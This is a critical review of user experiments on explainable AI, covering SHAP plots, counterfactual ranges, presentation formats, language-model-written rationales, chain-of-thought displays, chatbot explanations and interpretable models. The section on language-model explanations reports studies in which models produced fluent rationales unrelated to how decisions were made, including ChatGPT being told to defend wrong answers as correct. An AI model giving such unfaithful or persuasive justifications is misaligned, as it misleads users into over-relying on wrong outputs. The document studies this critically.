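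Ratings followed much the same pattern as scores. Participants found the force plot less informative than the bar chart, and the waterfall plot about as informative as the bar chart. Those who rated their plot as more informative also tended to get more answers right, whereas Delaunay found no such link between perceived and tested understanding.

Some of SHAP's defaults are odd. The waterfall plot runs from bottom to top, and the force plot puts positive contributions on the left. Collaris and colleagues reversed both and repeated the experiment with 279 new people, but scores did not noticeably improve. The force plot's disadvantage looked smaller, though the evidence for a real change was weak. With both samples combined, people who said they knew more about AI found the plots more informative but did slightly worse on the questions.

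Another of the nine questions was what would happen to the predicted price if a certain input increased. The right answer was "You cannot tell", because a SHAP value measures what the input's current value contributes, not what a different value would contribute. But 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense about houses, such as the idea that more crime means lower prices. A better drawing of the same values wouldn't show the effect of an increase, though a printed warning might stop people from inferring one.

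Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) measured trust, which Collaris and colleagues did not. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* reports their series of studies with 818 people who weren't machine-learning experts. The researchers first compared six plots from five explanation tools, including SHAP's waterfall and force plots. People understood biased models better with some plots than with others, and the better they understood a biased model, the less they trusted it. Because the tools also use different methods, this comparison alone can't show that the design of the plots caused these differences.

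Kaufman and colleagues then changed the designs themselves, for example by showing the size of each contribution or leaving readers to infer it. Such choices helped people detect bias slightly more accurately (by 0.22 standard deviations). Designs that made bias less noticeable raised trust by a similar amount (0.19), even though the model was just as biased and people understood it almost as well. Choosing a design by trust ratings alone would therefore have favored one that made bias harder to notice.

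### One altered point or a range

An ordinary counterfactual, or point counterfactual, describes a single altered case, while an interval counterfactual describes a range of them. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns $2,000 a month. A point counterfactual might be "You would have been approved with an income of $2,600," and an interval counterfactual might be "You would have been approved with any income between $2,500 and $3,400." Both assume that nothing else about the application changes.

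An applicant whose pay rises to $2,550 can tell the outcome from the range but not from the point. Someone earning $2,600 can also tell from the range that a $100 pay cut would not change the outcome. A reader of the point version might guess that $3,000 would be enough too, but that is certain only if the model never penalises a higher income, and complicated models sometimes do. Since the range includes the point and many other values, replacing one with the other changes the explanation's content as well as its shape.

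VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared points with ranges in a study of 252 Prolific users in the United States. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, evaluated loan applications using the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the term. Each participant saw one or the other kind of explanation, presented as a table, as sentences or as marks on number lines. The method that produced the ranges guarantees approval for any application that falls within all of them.

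| Measure | Point | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions right, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Perceived understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confident predictions, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

All three differences are large and remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. People who saw ranges were also more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the algorithm's decisions more.

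The test had three parts of four questions each. In the first, participants chose which of two changes, if either, was more likely to get an application approved. In the second, they predicted the decision on a new application. In the third, they looked at an approved application and picked the input for which a small change was most likely to lead to a rejection. Someone who guessed every answer would get about 4.3 of the 12 right, so the people who saw points did only a little better than chance.

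The test questions partly explain the advantage of ranges. To write the last four, VanNostrand and colleagues took an application that satisfied the explanation and moved one value close to the end of its approved range. People given the range could find that value by checking which one was near an end, but people given a point had no ends to check. The test therefore partly measured whether the explanation contained the answer. Applicants do need this information, so the advantage is practical, but it doesn't show that ranges present the same facts more clearly.

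Participants' descriptions of how they answered fit this reading. In the point group, 45 of 125 people judged applications by how close they were to the suggested values, which is unreliable because a nearby application can still be refused. In the range group, 59 of 127 checked whether the values fell inside the ranges. VanNostrand and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bove and colleagues in which people understood a loan model better after seeing several counterfactual points than after seeing one, which suggests that extra information helps even without a range.

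Neither version made a strange model seem sensible. Some explanations included advice for applicants to earn less and borrow more, and 69 of the 252 participants said they were confused about why the model required particular values. One participant found the criteria clear but couldn't see why they were valid.

### Tables, sentences and graphics with the same content

VanNostrand and colleagues' comparison of tables, sentences and number lines is a cleaner test of form, because all three had the same content and colours. Test scores hardly differed. The researchers calculated that the scores were 22 times as likely if presentation had no effect as if it had one. For perceived understanding the equivalent figure was about 5, which is weaker evidence that presentation had no effect. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly.

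Presentation did affect speed. People took 6.0 minutes over the test with number lines, 7.0 with tables and 8.2 with sentences, which they may have had to reread to find each value. Ranges made people more confident than points did in tables and sentences, but not on number lines. VanNostrand and colleagues warn that they deliberately made the three presentations similar, and that bolder designs might differ more.

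In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with a very different task. They asked 213 people to adjust an imaginary egg-cooking machine until it produced a soft-boiled egg. An optimiser, a program that searches for good settings by trying them out, recommended starting values. Everyone cooked some of the time with only these values and some of the time with added advice about which settings to adjust. The advice was a bar chart, a list of rules, or text that GPT-4 had written to a fixed template.

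Each of the three formats made people more likely to succeed, reduced the attempts they needed, and improved their understanding and confidence. There was no detectable difference between the formats in these effects. The information in them wasn't identical, because the rules gave a range for each setting worth adjusting, while the bars showed how much changing a setting was likely to worsen the result. But all three made it clear which settings to leave alone, and that may have been most of what people needed.

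### Do ranges help people learn a model?

In the loan experiment, the explanation stayed on the screen during the test. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, also tested people without the explanation on the screen. They asked 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks, to estimate the prices of Dutch houses with help from a random forest. Participants received no explanation, SHAP scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described changes that would lower the predicted price by 50,000. The researchers also randomly assigned each person a format, either sentences, a table or a graphic.

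For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's prediction and its explanation and then estimated the true price. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group's errors and those of the people who had no explanation. A negative number means smaller errors.

| Explanation | Difference in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | −0.10 | 0.163 |
| Point counterfactual | −0.12 | 0.079 |
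| Interval counterfactual | −0.16 | below 0.05 |

Only intervals did significantly better than the control group. Röber and colleagues report no significant differences among the three kinds of explanation, yet they conclude that intervals are clearly superior to the others. Intervals and points are 0.04 standard deviations apart, well within the uncertainty of either estimate. One p-value just under 0.05 and another just over it are very weak evidence that the two explanations differ.

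It's also doubtful that this task measures understanding. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the model, so anyone who copied its prediction would have done fairly well without reading the explanation.

The next 20 houses were a better test. Participants saw only the facts about each house and guessed the model's prediction, then got the answer and its explanation as feedback. The groups did not differ significantly. Over 40 rounds of interval explanations, participants apparently learned little about the model that they could apply to a new house.

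For the last 30 houses, participants chose whether they or the model should estimate the price. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the control group did, but only when all ten facts about the house were visible. When three were hidden, every group chose the model most of the time and the explanations made no difference. Intervals therefore increased reliance on the model without making people measurably better at predicting it.

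This experiment provides almost no evidence on how sentences, tables and graphics compare. Röber and colleagues adjusted for them in the analysis, and the interval results held, but they report no separate comparison of the three. Each of the 12 combinations of explanation and presentation had about 20 people, so such a comparison would have detected only large effects.

The loan and housing experiments are compatible if ranges mainly help people answer questions about the case they are shown. That may be enough for a refused applicant who wants to know what to change, but it is less useful to someone who has to judge how the model will treat other people.

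### Photographs, charts and layouts

Explanations can also consist of examples, such as past cases that resemble the new one. *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early laboratory experiment on such explanations. In it, 33 staff at a US national laboratory identified leaves with the help of a classifier that was right 71% of the time.

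Each explanation showed leaves of known species that were similar to the new leaf. They appeared in a grid with one column per species, in a tree that branched out from the new leaf, or in a graph with more links between similar leaves. The leaves were either grey photographs or rose charts, which are circular diagrams of the 14 measurements the classifier used. Every participant worked with all six combinations, and also with photographs and rose charts of the new leaf alone, with no explanation.

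The main measure was appropriate trust, the share of decisions in which people followed a correct recommendation or rejected a wrong one. Someone who always followed the classifier would have made the right decision for 20 of the 27 leaves in each series, or 74%.

People made better decisions with every explanation than with none. Their decisions were nearly perfect with photographs, which did better than rose charts by 1.90 standard deviations and reduced both overtrust and undertrust.

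However, a photograph shows details missing from the 14 measurements in a rose chart, and people can compare two leaves by eye without the classifier. The rose charts were more faithful because they showed the numbers the classifier used, but Yang and colleagues had left out the names of the measurements to avoid overwhelming people. Photographs probably helped participants check the classifier's answer without helping them understand how it got there.

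The layouts had weaker effects. With photographs, people made equally good decisions with all three, although they found the grid the most helpful. With rose charts, the tree led to better decisions than the grid, but most people preferred the grid and rated it easiest to understand, so letting users choose the layout would have led to worse decisions. Here too, the better layout contained more information, because the tree had links that the grid lacked.

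### How many features to mention

Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, varied the length of explanations along with their wording. They asked 280 Prolific users to rate single-sentence explanations of a credit-risk model, which mentioned one, two or three features and followed one of three patterns:

- Plain sentences gave the most important features according to LIME, in the form "Because X, the prediction is P."
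- Counterfactual sentences followed the usual "if X had been different" pattern.
- Complex counterfactuals added an "even if" clause about changes that would not have altered the prediction. The researchers wrote these by hand.

Each person rated eight explanations of one pattern, with different numbers of features. Explanations with more features seemed more complete. About 35% of answers called a one-feature explanation sufficiently detailed, compared with 50% for two features and 60% for three. Ratings for understandability peaked at two features, with over 80% of answers positive for both two and three features and under 75% for one.

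People found ordinary counterfactuals the most understandable, at 75% compared with about 70% for plain sentences and complex counterfactuals. Complex counterfactuals were the most likely to seem detailed enough. With each added feature, plain sentences became easier to understand, ordinary counterfactuals stayed about the same and complex counterfactuals became harder to understand.

Liedeker and colleagues then ranked the combinations from the simplest, a plain sentence with one feature, to the most complex, an "even if" sentence with three. Combinations near the middle got the best ratings overall, which the researchers call a sweet spot. This is plausible because a single feature can seem too little to justify a credit decision, while an "even if" sentence about three features is hard to read.

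The researchers describe these results as preliminary, with good reason. They chose the ranking themselves, and a different ranking would put different combinations in the middle. An "even if" sentence needs at least two features, so the one-feature group contained only the two simpler patterns. Since people found "even if" sentences the most detailed, some of the rise from 35% to 50% may be due to the pattern rather than the extra feature.

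The reported percentages are also hard to reconcile. The most understandable combinations got about 75% positive answers, yet the averages for two and three features are both above 80%, and an average can't be higher than the highest value in it. The significance tests also assume that every rating is independent, even though each person gave several.

A larger problem is that all the measures were self-ratings, and none tested understanding. Asking whether an explanation has "sufficient detail" also favours longer ones almost by definition. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) likewise reports that people gave higher ratings of understanding and trust after seeing charts with added written explanations, but such ratings can't show whether people learned anything from the added text.

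Other researchers have found drawbacks to longer explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which larger explanations slowed people down and made them less satisfied. Liedeker and colleagues cite work by Huysmans and colleagues in which people gave less accurate and less confident answers with larger representations of a model. These results don't necessarily conflict with a preference for two or three features over one, because three features still make a short explanation. The credit experiment didn't test lists long enough to find where length becomes a burden.

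### Which changes made a difference

The table sorts the changes by what they affected. "Scores" includes both answers to test questions and the quality of people's decisions.

| Change | Ratings | Scores | Added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart to waterfall plot (Collaris and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | Starting value and running total |
| Bar chart to force plot (Collaris and colleagues) | Lower | Lower, mainly at first sight | Starting value and total |
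| Point to range, loans (VanNostrand and colleagues) | Higher | Much higher | All other values in the range |
| Point to range, houses (Röber and colleagues) | Not measured | No significant change | All other values in the range |
| Table, sentences or number lines (VanNostrand and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | None |
| Bars, rules or text (Chakraborty and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | Slight differences |
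| Rose charts to photographs (Yang and colleagues) | Higher | Much higher | Everything visible in the photograph |
| Grid to tree, with rose charts (Yang and colleagues) | Lower | Higher | Links between leaves |
| One feature to two or three (Liedeker and colleagues) | Higher | Not measured | One or two more features |

The two largest gains in scores, from ranges and from photographs, came with a lot of new information. When the content stayed the same or nearly the same, changing the shape barely affected ratings or scores, but it did affect how long people took. Shape can still matter, though. The force plot shows everything the bar chart does and more, yet people did worse with it when they saw it first.

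Extra information did not always help either. The waterfall plot's running total brought no clear benefit, perhaps because people could add up the bars themselves. Ranges helped a great deal with loans because the questions were about exactly the information the ranges added. The best predictor of a higher score in these experiments seems to be whether the new version gives readers something they need for the task and couldn't easily work out from the old one.

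## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Researchers usually turn SHAP scores into a sentence by filling in a template, so the sentence contains little besides the scores. A language model given the same scores will pick some to mention and add background and reasons, so the content of the explanation changes along with its form.

A language model given the SHAP scores for the two-input disease model might write, "The risk is high because A and B make each other worse." That is true of this model but false of the one with the same scores and no interaction, even though the sentence reads equally well for both.

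Researchers have used language models to explain decisions in three ways:

- Verbalising: the language model receives the output of an existing method, such as a SHAP chart, and describes it in words. The chart may misrepresent the original model, and the text may misrepresent the chart.
- Writing a rationale: the language model gives reasons for a decision directly, with no attribution in between. The reasons may have nothing to do with how the decision came about.
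- Dialogue: people ask questions and the language model answers, either by running a method such as SHAP or from general knowledge.

### Text beside a chart

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel tested verbalising on 128 Prolific users in August 2026. Participants saw seven charts, including SHAP plots, LIME bars and a heat map of a circuit board, each from a different scenario. They saw every chart twice, once on its own and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Half saw all the texts in the first round and half in the second. Each time, they rated on five-point scales how well they understood the model being explained and how much they trusted its prediction.

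With the text, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and reported trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Both gains (0.35 and 0.26) are highly significant, and an earlier sample of 63 people who read texts by GPT-4o had similar gains (0.43 and 0.30). People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most, but about a quarter of the main sample rated their understanding lower with the text than without it.

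Truss and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gain in trust went together with the gain in perceived understanding. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points. Participants whose understanding rating rose by one extra point tended to raise their trust rating by an extra 0.682. Multiplying the two gives 0.239, nearly all of the 0.255-point gain in trust. The remaining 0.016 is indistinguishable from zero.

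The correlation of 0.682 is between people's ratings of how well they felt they understood the model and how much they trusted it, both given on the same page. It doesn't show that the text made people understand the model, or that understanding it made them trust it. Someone who liked the text may have raised both ratings, or may have felt that they understood the model because they trusted it. The researchers randomised the order in which people saw the texts, but they couldn't randomise how well people felt they understood. They acknowledge that the analysis doesn't establish a cause, and that a logical-sounding text may create only an illusion of understanding.

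The gain in trust is also less certain. Participants saw both versions, so they could guess what the researchers were interested in and rate the version with text more highly. Comparing only the first round avoids this problem, because each person had seen just one version by then. In that comparison, the gain in perceived understanding was still 0.35 (p = 0.004), but the gain in trust was only 0.10 (p = 0.40). Truss and colleagues attribute the loss of significance to the smaller amount of data. This is only part of the reason, because a gain of 0.26 would have been significant even with the wider margin of error. But among the 75 people who passed every attention check, the first-round gain in trust was 0.28 (p = 0.055), so the effect may well be real.

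The time people spent on each page raises a bigger doubt. The circuit board text is about 200 words long and takes around 50 seconds to read at a normal pace. Participants spent a median of 14.8 seconds on that page, including time to enter their ratings, and 16.0 seconds on the same page without the text. Most can't have read the whole text, and many probably read only a few lines. Yet this scenario had the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points. The people who saw GPT-4o's texts spent about twice as long on pages with text, but their gains were only slightly larger.

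The experiment had no control text of the same length, with similar headings but no useful information about the model, so it can't show how much of the gain came merely from having a text there. It also didn't test understanding. Truss and colleagues recommend that future evaluations include comprehension checks and tests of whether people can spot errors.

The texts also contained information that wasn't in the charts, because GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to include an analogy, a practical implication and any known improvements in accuracy. The circuit-board text, for example, included the finding that heat maps had raised human inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which could make readers more trusting. Three of the seven texts included performance figures. Leaving out those scenarios reduces the gains only slightly, to 0.33 and 0.22, so the figures weren't the main cause.

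The researchers had compared six language models and chosen the one that made the fewest errors in describing the charts. This was sensible, but it means the experiment can't show how people react to fluent explanations that are wrong.

### Rationales that need not be faithful

Researchers were generating rationales before today's language models existed. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) asked 60 people to play Frogger, an arcade game about a frog crossing a road and a river, and to explain each move aloud. They used the resulting explanations, about 2,000 in all, to train a small neural network that took the state of the game and a move and produced a reason for the move. They acknowledged that such reasons do not necessarily reveal how a game-playing program decides.

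In the first of two studies, 128 people rated the generated reasons above randomly chosen ones but below the best human ones. In the second, 65 people compared two versions of the network. One used only the squares near the frog, which were enough for a program to learn to play well, and the other used the whole board. When asked which version gave them more confidence in the program, 48 people chose the whole-board version and 15 chose the other. The moves in the study came from human players, so neither version was explaining a program's reasoning. For a program that uses only the nearby squares, the whole-board version would be less faithful, because it could cite things the program had no access to.

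In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to read 80 chest X-rays each. For every X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map (a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the AI's suggestion), 20 with a written rationale and 20 with both.

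Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. An explanation of a wrong suggestion can still score well, for example if it accurately describes a shadow on the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. Kayser and colleagues distinguish this kind of correctness from faithfulness, which they did not measure.

The table gives differences in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, estimated by a statistical model that accounts for participants' skill and the images' difficulty. "Good" and "poor" explanations are those in the upper and lower halves of the correctness ratings.

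| AI's suggestion | Explanation | Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Any | Text against map | −6.2 |
| Wrong | Any | Text against both | −7.3 |
| Wrong | Good | Text against no explanation | −10.1 |
| Right | Poor | Text against map | +6.6 |
| Right | Poor | Text against both | +5.7 |
| Right with a good explanation, or wrong with a poor one | | Both against text | +7.1 |
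| Right with a good explanation, or wrong with a poor one | | Both against no explanation | +6.3 |

People were more inclined to agree with the AI when it gave text alone, accepting 67.3% of its suggestions compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This made them less accurate when the AI was wrong and more accurate when it was right but badly explained. These effects cancelled out over all the X-rays, and average accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the four conditions, would not have revealed the problem. The evidence is strongest for the last two rows (p < 0.005). The others reach only p < 0.05, which is less convincing given the number of comparisons.

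Participants' preferences did not reflect these risks. On average, they ranked text alone first and saliency maps last, below even having no explanation. They also thought the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both made the same suggestions.

The text and the map came from different procedures, so written language alone may not explain the over-reliance. A language model trained on radiologists' reports wrote the text after receiving the AI's suggested finding, so its task was always to support that finding. It had also learned the vocabulary and confident tone of real reports. The map only marked regions, and participants had to work out for themselves what those regions showed. Text might have been less persuasive if it had only listed the highlighted regions. Adding the map probably helped because people could check the written claims against a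 specific part of the image, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

### Human and machine explanations of the same task

A rationale can even come from a different model than the one it is supposed to explain. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) used ChatGPT to explain answers that BERT, a smaller language model, had found in short passages of text. They gave ChatGPT the passage, the question and BERT's answer, and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. ChatGPT had no information about how BERT worked.

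For comparison, the researchers asked 40 people to answer similar questions and explain their answers by writing a reason or highlighting words. Of the 82 written reasons, 60 just copied or paraphrased the relevant part of the passage. Another 136 people then judged eight answers each, four right and four wrong. Depending on their group, they saw explanations by people, by ChatGPT or by attribution methods for neural networks, or no explanation. One comparison group saw only the answer highlighted in the passage, and another saw only a copied or paraphrased extract.

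People accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. The table shows how often each group judged an answer correctly. The text and highlighting groups judged different sets of questions, so each had its own control group.

| Text explanations | Judgments right | Highlighted words | Judgments right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | None | 79% |
| Reasons written by people | 77% | Chosen by people | 72% |
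| ChatGPT | 68% | Integrated gradients | 81% |
| Extract from the passage | 68% | Conservative LRP | 73% |
| | | The answer only | 72% |

Integrated gradients and conservative LRP are the two attribution methods. None of the differences within either half of the table is significant, so there's no good evidence that any explanation helped or harmed people's judgments. People found the human highlights more helpful than those from either attribution method, by 1.2 points out of five for integrated gradients. But they found simply highlighting the answer about as helpful as the human highlights.

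Pafla and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more made worse judgments (a correlation of −0.38), as did people who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). They describe a dilemma in which a good explanation of a wrong answer may persuade people to accept it. This is plausible, and the X-ray results support it, but the correlations could also have arisen because participants rated their trust after judging all eight answers. Someone who had caught four wrong answers had good reason to distrust the AI, whatever the explanations were like. Distrust was also the better policy when half of the answers were wrong, but it might not be with a more accurate AI.

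People trusted the AI more when they saw an extract from the passage than when they saw ChatGPT's fluent explanations. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's longer explanations may have seemed complicated or made deception easier. An extract is also easier to check, because the reader can find it in the passage. Each of these groups had only about 15 people, so the finding needs to be replicated.

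Pafla and colleagues told all participants that an AI had written the explanations, including those written by people, because they expected the label to matter. They cite Mok and colleagues, who found that people preferred predictions labelled as human to identical ones labelled as AI, though explanations may be different. The texts by GPT-5.6 Sol also appeared under the heading "AI-generated explanation", and no group saw them under a human name. Researchers would need to show the same explanation under both labels to find out whether naming the author changes its ratings.

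### Step-by-step reasoning on the screen

Many language models can also show a chain of thought, which is reasoning that leads up to their answer. The model generates this text too, and it may be an unfaithful account of how the model reached the answer, even though it looks like a record of that process.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of thought that contained deliberate errors. Their trust depended most on whether they agreed with the final answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. They detected fewer errors when their agreement and trust were higher. They were poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because readers fill in such gaps themselves, as they do when an everyday argument leaves a premise unstated.

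As in the question-answering experiment, trust and missed errors could be linked because trusting people read less carefully or because people who miss an error have no reason to become less trusting. In either case, a designer can learn little about the quality of the reasoning from their trust. People who already accept the answer may treat the steps as confirmation.

Showing all the reasoning also makes an explanation long. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that compared different ways of displaying explanations, using eight problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. One group saw the full reasoning with each answer, and another saw a summary of it. The two displays differ in length but are based on the same reasoning, although a summary may also leave out the step that contains a mistake. Participants answered yes or no to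 whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. This question measures perceived understanding, so people could answer yes even if the chain of thought was entirely unfaithful.

### Explanations in conversation

Unlike a fixed text, a dialogue lets people ask about whatever they don't understand. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared dialogue with a dashboard in an experiment with 306 people. Participants decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The dashboard and the chat offered the same five explanation methods, including SHAP, counterfactuals and the path through a decision tree. In the basic chat, people chose from a list of questions. In an enhanced version, they could type freely, and a language model wrote answers based on the methods' output.

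He and colleagues found that the chat improved users' understanding and trust to a limited extent compared with the dashboard. Users of both relied too much on the AI, and the language model made this worse. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works much better than they do. Since the underlying methods were the same, this is fairly good evidence that form affects reliance. But people who ask different questions receive different information, and the language model also changed the wording of the answers, so the study doesn't test form alone.

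Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, found clearer benefits when they used dialogue to teach people how to read explanations. The 60 participants, who had no expertise in AI, saw image classifiers explained by LIME, SHAP or one of two other attribution methods. A third then discussed the explanations with EMCEE, a chatbot the researchers had trained for this purpose. Another third talked to LLaVA-1.5, the general model EMCEE is based on. The rest reread the material for 15 minutes, about as long as the average conversation.

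Beforehand and afterwards, participants had to choose the most accurate of three image classifiers by looking at their explanations. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The table averages the results over the four attribution methods. Understanding and trust are on seven-point scales.

| Group | Right choices before | Right choices after | Change in perceived understanding | Change in trust |
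|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 45% | 47% | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% | +0.80 | +0.30 |
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% | +1.30 | +0.88 |

In this experiment, tested understanding rose along with the ratings, and extra time alone can't explain the gain because the rereading group barely improved. But the weaker chatbot, LLaVA-1.5, produced over 60% of EMCEE's gain in perceived understanding and less than 40% of its gain in right choices. These proportions are rough because each group had only 20 people. Three annotators checked 30 answers from each chatbot and judged about 72% of LLaVA-1.5's to be factually correct, compared with 83% of EMCEE's. So people who talked to LLaVA-1.5 felt they understood much more, even though over a quarter of its answers were probably wrong.

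The conversations also supplied facts that the rereading group never received. Participants asked 358 questions, 87 of them about basic matters such as what a deep learning model is. A well-written page of answers to common questions might have helped as much as a chatbot. Including a group that read such a page would have shown whether the dialogue itself made a difference.

Another weakness of the test is that Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose images for which the more accurate classifiers had the more sensible-looking explanations. A participant could therefore do well by learning to prefer whichever explanation looked most sensible. The same habit would have misled the doctors and students who read chest X-rays, because some of the wrong suggestions they saw came with good explanations.

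## Direct comparisons of interpretable models with post-hoc explanations

If Rudin is right about interpretable models, people should understand a readable model better than an unreadable one with a post-hoc explanation. Few researchers have compared the two directly, and their results conflict. In a French experiment on loans, a points system did much better than SHAP on two of three tests. In an American experiment on schools and house prices, trees and formulas did no better overall than a random forest, and people found them more confusing.

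### A refused loan explained four ways

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. They had asked for €1,500 over 26 months, with repayments that would take 4% of their disposable income. They had worked for five years, owned a car and had one earlier loan approval from the same bank. Each group of 100 people saw one of the following:

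- No explanation.
- The complete points table of a logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up points for each input. The applicant scored 201 and needed more than 210.
- SHAP values for a small neural network, with green bars for inputs that helped the application and red bars for inputs that hurt it.
- Two counterfactuals for the same neural network. The bank would have accepted a loan of €3,000 to €4,000, or one lasting less than 12 months.

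Both models were built from the same German credit data and were about equally accurate. Participants rated how well they thought they understood the algorithm, could change their application to make it succeed, and could predict the results of other applications. They then answered two factual questions on each of these three topics.

| Measure | No explanation | Points table | SHAP | Counterfactuals |
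|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding (of 7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Tested understanding (of 2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Perceived ability to change the outcome (of 7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Tested ability to change the outcome (of 2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Perceived ability to predict other cases (of 7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Tested ability to predict other cases (of 2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

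SHAP significantly raised people's ratings of their own ability to change the outcome, by 0.49 points, but their scores for actually doing so rose by only 0.06, which was not significant. Counterfactuals significantly raised people's ratings of their ability to predict other cases, but significantly lowered their scores. Only the points table significantly improved all six measures.

The paper's significance tests compare each explanation with no explanation, so they don't establish that the points table beat SHAP. However, the averages and the overall test statistics are enough to work out the missing comparisons:

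| Measure | Points table minus SHAP | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | +0.45 | 0.04 |
| Tested understanding | −0.16 | 0.11 |
| Perceived ability to change the outcome | +0.38 | 0.04 |
| Tested ability to change the outcome | +0.81 | below 0.001 |
| Perceived ability to predict other cases | +0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Tested ability to predict other cases | +0.42 | below 0.001 |

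The points table's lead on two of the tests is therefore secure. Its lead in perceived understanding is much less secure, and SHAP's small lead in tested understanding could be due to chance. John-Mathews calls these results preliminary, and each test had only two questions. John-Mathews nevertheless ends the paper by advising practitioners to prefer simple models wherever they can.

### Which explanations contained the answers

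Each test favoured the explanations that showed the answers to that test. In the test of understanding, people had to say whether their repayment rate and their years in work had counted for or against them. The colours of the SHAP bars showed this, but people with the points table had to work it out, for example by comparing the 36 points for their repayment rate with the points for other rates.

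The next two questions asked which new loan amount and which new duration would improve the chances of approval. The right answers were €3,500 and eight months. The points table listed the points for every amount and duration, and the counterfactuals named ranges that included both answers. The SHAP bars showed only how the current amount and duration had counted. (Someone who followed the right answer and asked for €3,500 would have scored exactly 210 and still been refused, but the question was only about improving the chances.)

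To test whether people could predict other cases, John-Mathews asked them what would happen if the applicant had life insurance instead of a car, or more past approvals. Only the points table covered these changes. The paper also doesn't report what the neural network would have done with such an applicant, so the expected answers may not have been right for it.

People who saw SHAP bars had no sound way to answer the last four questions. The only answer the bars justified was "I don't know", which was an option but earned no credit. This scoring may also explain why counterfactuals lowered the scores for predicting other cases. People who had just read two statements about amount and duration may have been readier to admit that they didn't know about life insurance. John-Mathews suggests instead that counterfactuals distract people from the rest of the model and could become tools of manipulation.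 The published scores don't separate wrong answers from admissions of ignorance, so readers can't use them to decide between these accounts.

People sometimes missed the answer even when the explanation showed it. The counterfactuals nearly stated the right amount and duration, yet people who read them scored only 1.05 out of 2, about what guessing would give. Common sense probably misled them, since most people would expect a smaller loan to be easier to get and a longer one easier to repay, but in this model both changes hurt the application. That would also explain why people with no explanation scored well below chance. People who saw the points table scored 0.31 points higher here than those who read the counterfactuals (p ≈ 0.003), perhaps because a strange rule is harder to dismiss when the reader can see all of it.

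The experiment is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems. To make the comparison fair, John-Mathews picked an applicant for whom both models had the same post-hoc explanation. A bank could therefore have used the logistic regression and shown this applicant the same SHAP bars, and participants would presumably have answered in the same way. Seeing a whole scoring rule, rather than an explanation of one decision, helped people. Interpretable models still have a practical advantage here, because no bank could print a neural network's whole rule on a page that applicants could use.

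### Whether people noticed a sexist model

*Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021) used the same four conditions with 800 people and added a test of trust. Half the participants read about a model that ignored gender. The other half imagined being a woman the algorithm had refused because of her gender. A good explanation should make people trust such a decision less.

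| Explanation | Trust, model ignores gender | Trust, sexist model | Critical comments, model ignores gender | Critical comments, sexist model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points table | 3.7 | 3.7 | 35% | 51% |
| SHAP | 3.7 | 3.3 | 44% | 55% |
| Counterfactuals | 3.6 | 3.7 | 39% | 38% |

With SHAP, people trusted the sexist decision significantly less and thought it less fair. John-Mathews's conclusion that only SHAP significantly exposed the sexism is too strong, because the points table raised the share of people who criticised the decision by 16 percentage points (p = 0.02), more than SHAP's 11 points (p = 0.1). The counterfactuals could not expose the sexism because they mentioned only the amount and duration of the loan and were worded the same for both models.

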